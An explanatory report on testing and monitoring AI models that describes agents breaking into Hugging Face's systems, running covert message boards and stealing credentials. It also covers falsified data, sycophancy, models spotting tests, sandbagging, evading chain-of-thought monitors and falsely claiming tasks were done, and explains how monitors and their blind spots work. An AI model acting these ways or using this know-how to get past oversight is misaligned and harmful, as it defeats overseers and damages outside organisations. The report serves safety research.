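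Researchers have since tried sampling many different inputs, studying rare outputs that arise by chance, and using a model's internal activity to guide the search, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Automated red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method, called deployment simulation, that OpenAI's researchers tested. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the rate it finds is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same procedure to real traffic to check the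 forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some of these types. On those, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests 54 percent, barely better than chance. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

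The stricter trial was GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where developers most need a forecast. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

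Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for chat, but a faithful copy is much harder to build for agents, because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm the researchers want to forecast, so they have another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model was given the original records, the code and other aids, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

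### One test from beginning to end

Developers also test for particular dangers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wanted to know whether its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would do something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes the test:

1. The testers chose a behaviour to look for, in this case attacks on systems outside the assigned task.
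2. They built a situation that would tempt a model into it. They took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and planted a second copy of the text in nearby infrastructure that was easier to break into.
3. They ran the model without the safeguards that customers' versions have, in order to see what the model itself would do.
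4. They counted the runs in which it attacked the planted target, and compared the result with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the assigned problems honestly.

OpenAI warns that this zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and a second test in the same document supports the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as planting harmful code in outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500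 (0.4 percent). The rate of roughly the same fault in one model therefore ranged from 0 to 12 percent, depending on the situation.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean test, the tester wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual answer is the value at which so clean a result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

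(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a thousand runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. A model that did a million tasks a day could still fail at up to 3,000 of them.

Serious failures can be rare in testing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation, or about one incident per 47,000 runs.

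| Number of runs | Upper limit on the failure rate if all are clean | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 47,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 141,000 | 0.002% | 5% |

A test of ordinary size would almost certainly have missed it. Such a test can also miss less extreme cases. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification.

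The figure of one in 47,000 is uncertain. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same organisation. Counting runs instead of incidents gives a rate of one in 23,500, and a test of 1,000 runs would still miss the behaviour 96 percent of the time. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. If a search catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result doubles to 6/*n*.

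More seriously, the runs were not independent. All four incidents occurred in exercises from one outside partner, with internet access left open by mistake, and the runs involved several models. If repeats of an exercise tend to give similar results, a thousand runs of 50 exercises may provide little more information than 50 runs. The upper limit is then about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

It also matters why a failure is rare. Its overall rate is the chance that a certain situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the model fails in it. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The failure seems to have been rare because the situation was rare. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no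 warning, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and couldn't be solved within the rules. One well-chosen new exercise would have helped, while running the old ones a hundred thousand more times might not have helped much.

As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards. They concede that this fails if a new model's abilities create situations that do not occur in old conversations.

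### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-5.2 by showing complete records of its work to separate copies of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies correctly identified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from each type of traditional test, and misclassified 5.38 percent of the real conversations as tests. They seem to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

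A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. In simulated deployments, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate, which is a strong argument for testing on real conversations.

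More recent figures for test awareness are higher. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments over three days. In 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it was being tested, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, the rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model was so often aware of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

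Simulated deployment was also less effective at keeping Astra from noticing that it was being tested. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent Codex, 9.6 percent of Astra's runs showed awareness of a test, compared with 2.8 percent of Sol's and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer. This is decent evidence that Astra did not behave better only because it noticed the test, though the check cannot detect awareness that a model leaves out of its chain of thought.

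Models that suspect a test may behave better than usual, but they may also behave worse, because harm in a simulation hurts nobody. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and AISI could not yet say how far this explained the attacks. Anthropic's models mistakenly treated real companies as part of an exercise. Test results may therefore overstate or understate the danger.

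A model could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to evade the monitors, so the finding is evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it does unprompted. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already warned in February that reliable testing before release was getting harder, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as models learned to tell tests from real use.

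### Tests that run out

A test can become too easy to measure a model's full ability, even if the model is honest. By February 2026, the strongest models had nearly reached the limit of METR's enlarged task set. ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, reached its limit a few months later. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on it, after Sol had scored 78.5 percent.

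A perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability, so it doesn't show whether Astra could solve slightly harder problems or much harder ones. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws during training, since they were already public. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. These flaws became known between June and August 2026. During the test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

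Developers can usually replace a test that is no longer useful, but the replacement takes time, and its results are hard to compare with older ones. On a 20-problem test, one more or one fewer success changes the score by five percentage points. Safety tests can also become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for hidden malicious instructions because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. Astra scored 99.99 percent on the test that measures whether users can override a developer's instructions.

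### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of testing before a release had little to do with rare failures, models that suspect they are being tested, or worn-out tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

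OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

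OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares their reactions, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced employees also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not made a test for it part of the release process.

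The company trusted good trial results over the vague unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision. The results were weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like an agreeable model, so a trial that measures whether they like it will count sycophancy as an improvement. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. Only the experts noticed the problem, although they couldn't say exactly what it was.

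| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the older version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

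The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the old version was back after about five. In terms of response time, people guided this system fairly well, because the effect was common enough to show within a weekend and the old model was still available. But restoring it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the A/B results were good.

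### Astra's hacking abilities

Testing has also helped people decide how to release models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests of Astra changed its release date and which users got access to what.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own safety rules, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet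 stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

Further tests removed the doubt, and on 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level. In these tests, Astra worked with experts to find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

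The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities. It had also trained the model to refuse more often and added monitors that can stop a task. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse still had to pass other safeguards. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work as well.

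Astra's hacking ability was easier to test for than GPT-4o's sycophancy because OpenAI knew what it was looking for and had written down a threshold. A single working attack is also enough to prove that a model has the ability. Tests before release are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, because a model that passes every test may still cause harm later.

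However, OpenAI wrote the threshold itself and judged its own safeguards good enough while under strong commercial pressure to release. Some of the danger also arises before the release decision. Anthropic's models did damage during the tests, and OpenAI's rules now require safeguards for Astra even when only its own employees are using it.

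## What monitoring of running systems can show

Monitoring covers what a model does when customers use it and during the developer's own training runs, so it can reveal unexpected problems in situations that nobody thought to include in tests before release. To help people guide the system, an alert must be correct and reach someone who can stop the run before the harm happens.

### From an action to an alert

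Suppose an agent is working on a programming exercise, comes across a password for somebody else's system and tries it. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described a monitoring system that would handle such an action roughly like this:

1. The system collects the agent's commands, the results and whatever reasoning is available.
2. While the model writes, small detectors called *activation classifiers* check its internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). If they pick up a possible problem, the system passes the run on.
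3. Larger AI models examine the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
4. If the concern holds up, the system sends an alert. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
5. Those teams can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

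The cheap detectors go first because a large model costs far more to run. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something suspicious, which may be well after the agent acted. The teams have a further 30 minutes, so a response that meets both targets can still come an hour after detection. Agents can do a lot in that time. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave another the go-ahead for an unauthorised action and a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

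Neither of these August posts reports how often staff meet the targets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves an alert, but OpenAI wrote only that the teams are "expected to pause" it. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says it is still building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond. Until that works, a person must stop expensive research over an alert that may be false. In June, staff looked into an alert about the same agents' activity and let the run continue.

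### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Some monitors check an action before the system takes it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any command that needs special permissions and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

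A check like this prevents the harm, but the agent has to wait for it, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Developers therefore have good reason to block only the riskiest actions and review the rest afterwards. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier OpenAI monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent had already deleted files or sent out data, the review came too late to prevent that, though it could help people repair the damage and avoid similar cases.

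### Coverage and accuracy

A monitor's *coverage* is the share of runs it watches, and its accuracy is how well it judges them. The share of harmful runs that it catches is the product of two numbers:

share caught = share of harmful runs watched × share of those that the monitor recognises.

If a monitor covers 60 percent of harmful runs and detects 95 percent of those, it catches 57 percent of all harmful runs. Perfect detection would raise that to 60 percent, while covering every run at the same detection rate would raise it to 95 percent.

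Monitoring failed in July 2026 because it did not cover the hacking evaluations from which the agents escaped. OpenAI was already monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and many of its training runs. High overall coverage can therefore mislead, because the few unmonitored runs may be the most dangerous. These evaluations ran a very capable model with reduced safeguards on the task of breaking into software.

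OpenAI has since widened its coverage and now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. From 7 August the requirement also covered all internal use of Astra with tools, and from Astra's release in September it covered customers' use too.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But while reviewing the incident, OpenAI had improved its monitoring to recognise exactly this sort of behaviour. The claim is therefore good evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that they would catch something new.

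### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if real problems are rare. Suppose one run in 47,000 is harmful, which is about the rate of serious incidents Anthropic found in its hacking exercises. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would catch about 20 of the 21 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 50 would be real.

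In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *s* the share of these that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, almost everything depends on *f*. With *s* at 95 percent, a million runs give:

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
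|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

A monitor that caught every harmful run would add just one real alert to each row. Developers gain much more by sending the alerts through a second, more careful check, as OpenAI's staged system does. If the second check keeps 95 percent of the real alerts in the 0.1 percent row and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones, staff receive 19 real alerts and 10 false ones.

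This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If one language model misclassifies a legitimate security exercise as an attack, another may well do the same. An OpenAI researcher says the company checks each run of its coding agents several times with different models, including older ones, which should help.

Attacks that involve many runs are also easier to catch than single bad runs. If six runs take part and the monitor has a 50 percent chance of catching each, it misses all six only 1.6 percent of the time, again assuming its mistakes are independent.

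The real figures look better than the example. OpenAI's earlier monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level across tens of millions of coding runs over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. That is at most about one such alert per 10,000 runs, which people can handle. However, a low number of alerts can mean either that little went wrong or that the monitor missed a lot. The monitor did flag everything that employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence that it misses little, because employees notice only a fraction of what their agents do.

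### What a chain of thought adds

A command to copy a folder may be part of a backup or a theft. The agent's chain of thought often shows which, and may do so before the agent acts. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked access token and that "This is arguably unauthorized." It also wrote that its goal was still to solve its task. The commands alone would have shown the access, but not that the agent had recognised it might not be allowed.

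*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes, explains why this evidence exists. The usual kind of language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a task needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, which a model needs on hard tasks but can do without on easy ones. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity for monitoring fragile, because new training methods or model designs might remove it. They asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

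A chain of thought can be useful even if it is an incomplete record of the computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. A model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

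Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the request and ask whether the monitor can see its influence. For instance, the researchers add a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D.
- **Process tests** use mathematics and physics problems that people can solve only with one of a few known theorems. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of these theorems in its reasoning.
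- **Outcome tests** use situations in which the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should say so.

In an intervention test, a model that chooses D after a hint might have chosen it anyway. Suppose it picks D 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 points, or about 71 percent of the D answers. Nobody can tell which D answers the hint caused, so Guan and colleagues require the monitor to report an influence in at least 71 percent of all D answers given with the hint.

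GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did clearly better with the agent's chain of thought alone than with its actions and final answers, and generally did best with all of them. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, did not materially reduce monitorability in the amounts then in use. Developers can improve monitorability somewhat by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can perform as well, but it costs more to run.

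Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it passes. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98. The score doesn't depend on how rare bad cases are, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But at a rate of one harmful run in 47,000, the 99 percent monitor would raise about 475 false alerts for every real one, so a high score doesn't mean that people could act on the alerts. Guan and colleagues say false alarms have not been a big obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's own coding traffic, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

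Their tests also found cases where monitoring the chain of thought failed. In one group of tasks, the tools were broken or essential information was missing, and some models falsely claimed to have finished. Such a lie takes no planning, so the chain of thought may contain no trace of it. That fits the position paper's argument and is somewhat reassuring about elaborate attacks, which do take planning, but less so about small dishonest acts that add up.

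Training can also make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's experiments have shown that a model penalised for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought can learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident with several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

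### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

According to the system card passages quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI measured monitorability both without doing anything to change what the model revealed (the non-adversarial tests) and after giving it a reason to evade the monitor (the adversarial tests). Monitorability fell even in the non-adversarial tests. The Stack quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths," so the decline was not limited to monitors that see only the chain of thought.

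Forkast reports that in tests where OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, Astra scored 60.9 percent for control over its own chain of thought, and Sol scored 16.1 percent at the same length. When OpenAI prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the cases. In the example of a million runs, a monitor this weak would find two of the 21 harmful runs instead of 20, with as many false alerts as before.

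That comparison is a worst case, because the monitors OpenAI uses in practice also see the agent's actions, and nobody normally tells a model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

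The last point is harder to judge if an AI monitor counts violations partly by reading chains of thought, because a model that reveals less will then seem to behave better. Results based on actions are stronger evidence, and Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's test with the planted target. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but developers are now less able to detect when it misbehaves.

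Korbak, now at OpenAI, wrote that the trend deeply worried him because chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI currently uses it for. One model is weak evidence for such a definite forecast, especially as Guan and colleagues had found no general decline in earlier models. OpenAI says it is still investigating.

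Astra's design may or may not be part of the cause. It uses a *looped Transformer*, which sends information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can take place before the model writes anything. Forkast blames this design for less readable reasoning. The safety experts in a report by Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without one, a company that keeps its models readable may give up some performance while its competitors do not.

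### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model stops writing down its reasoning, people might still read it from the model's internal activity, which is what *interpretability* research tries to do. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The simplest tool for reading them is a *probe*. To build one, researchers collect activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers and find weights that separate the two groups. The probe then scores new text by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. This takes so little computation that a developer can run the probe at every token.

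In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes of this kind. They trained the probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then applied them to more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat answers, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers. They called the method promising but not yet a sufficient defence.

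The base-rate problem explains much of that caution. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 10,000 false alerts in a million harmless answers. Checking every token requires an even lower error rate. A detector that wrongly flags one token in a million would flag about 1 percent of harmless 10,000-token runs if its errors were independent.

OpenAI already uses activation classifiers in its monitoring, which is an example of interpretability applied while a model runs. The classifiers only select runs for closer examination, so their false alarms use computing time but don't reach people directly. They may not be able to replace the chain of thought, because a classifier recognises the pattern it learned from its examples and may miss a new kind of misconduct. It also gives a score without an explanation, so the later stages of monitoring still need readable reasoning or clear actions to establish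 what the model is doing.

So far, people have mostly explained AI behaviour afterwards, by reading text. When OpenAI investigated why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it reviewed their chains of thought, actions and outputs. It learned, for example, that agents had shared data in unauthorised ways more often as training went on. OpenAI concluded from its Astra results that it needs auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. For now, internal activity can help trigger an intervention, but people can seldom tell from it why they should intervene.

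### Detection from outside the company

All this monitoring belongs to the developer, who also decides what to publish. Outsiders have far less to work with. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked at whether they could detect an AI system that had escaped human control by using public sources, as investigators of weapons programmes and human-rights abuses do. After 14 interviews with specialists, they listed 12 kinds of trace. These four show the range:

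| Trace | How feasible it is to watch | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Network traffic to the services that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of a system on other computers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Activity without breaks or at inhuman speed | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

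Bollinger and colleagues consider the traffic the most reliable signal. Most advanced models run in the data centres of a few cloud companies, so an agent that needs such a model for each step of its reasoning has to keep contacting them. The public mostly can't see this traffic, though the cloud companies can, so the paper's finding supports making those companies share data more than it supports relying on public sources.

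Published conversations are easier to collect, and the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used them to document hundreds of incidents. But users publish what seems odd to them, so the collection can't show how common these incidents are, and it will miss any that users don't notice.

Bollinger and colleagues expect the nearer danger to come from ordinary agents working inside institutions rather than from escaped ones. In December 2025, a coding agent assigned a routine repair at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They also found that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, so outsiders may need to monitor the operators as well as the agent.

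They admit that public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody had validated their methods on a confirmed case. A possible case followed less than three weeks after they published. OpenAI's agents left some public traces during the Hugging Face attack, including a rigged dataset and a public copy of private test data. An outsider could have seen these traces, but would have had to find them on a busy site and then connect them to OpenAI. Hugging Face, which had access to its own systems, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Victims may be better placed to detect such attacks than investigators who rely on public sources.

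Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence services use to warn of war. They list seven indicators, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and separate these theoretical signs from *indications*, which are documented cases. The cases then determine a warning level:

- **Level 0:** no indicators observed anywhere
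- **Level 1:** cases only in research or controlled tests
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm
- **Level 5:** control has broken down, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale

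A shared scale could help governments agree before a crisis on what to do at each level. But this one combines how widespread the problem is with how serious it is, and one can increase without the other. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, yet it did measurable harm to another company, which is part of Level 4. A government that waited for incidents to become widespread would have treated the attack as a minor warning.

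## How long it took to discover what AI agents had done in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The published timelines show how long people took to notice what the agents were doing, understand it and stop it. OpenAI's is the most detailed and gives the times of many events to the minute, in UTC.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

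OpenAI's agents could install software from an internal server called Artifactory without going onto the internet. Many of them shared one login. OpenAI dates the first stray file an agent left on the server to 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

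By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any action that followed.

On 26 June agents working on the ExploitGym hacking exercises made themselves administrators of the server. The next day a security tool alerted staff to a scan of the internal network. The people who investigated traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and realised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

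The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Staff investigated the outage on 5 July and found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

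The server was repaired quickly, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new message board the same day.

The repair had closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the old message board and internet access were available. The delay since May had therefore left a fault in place and also given the model time to practise.

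On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed in public and shared them. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's live systems. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

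Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion. Its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, including the agents' preparations on other parties' systems. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they obtained the first secrets.

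Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the same internal server. Agents had now turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created another administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, they solved one of their assigned exercises.

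On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies combined their findings within a day of OpenAI's alert.

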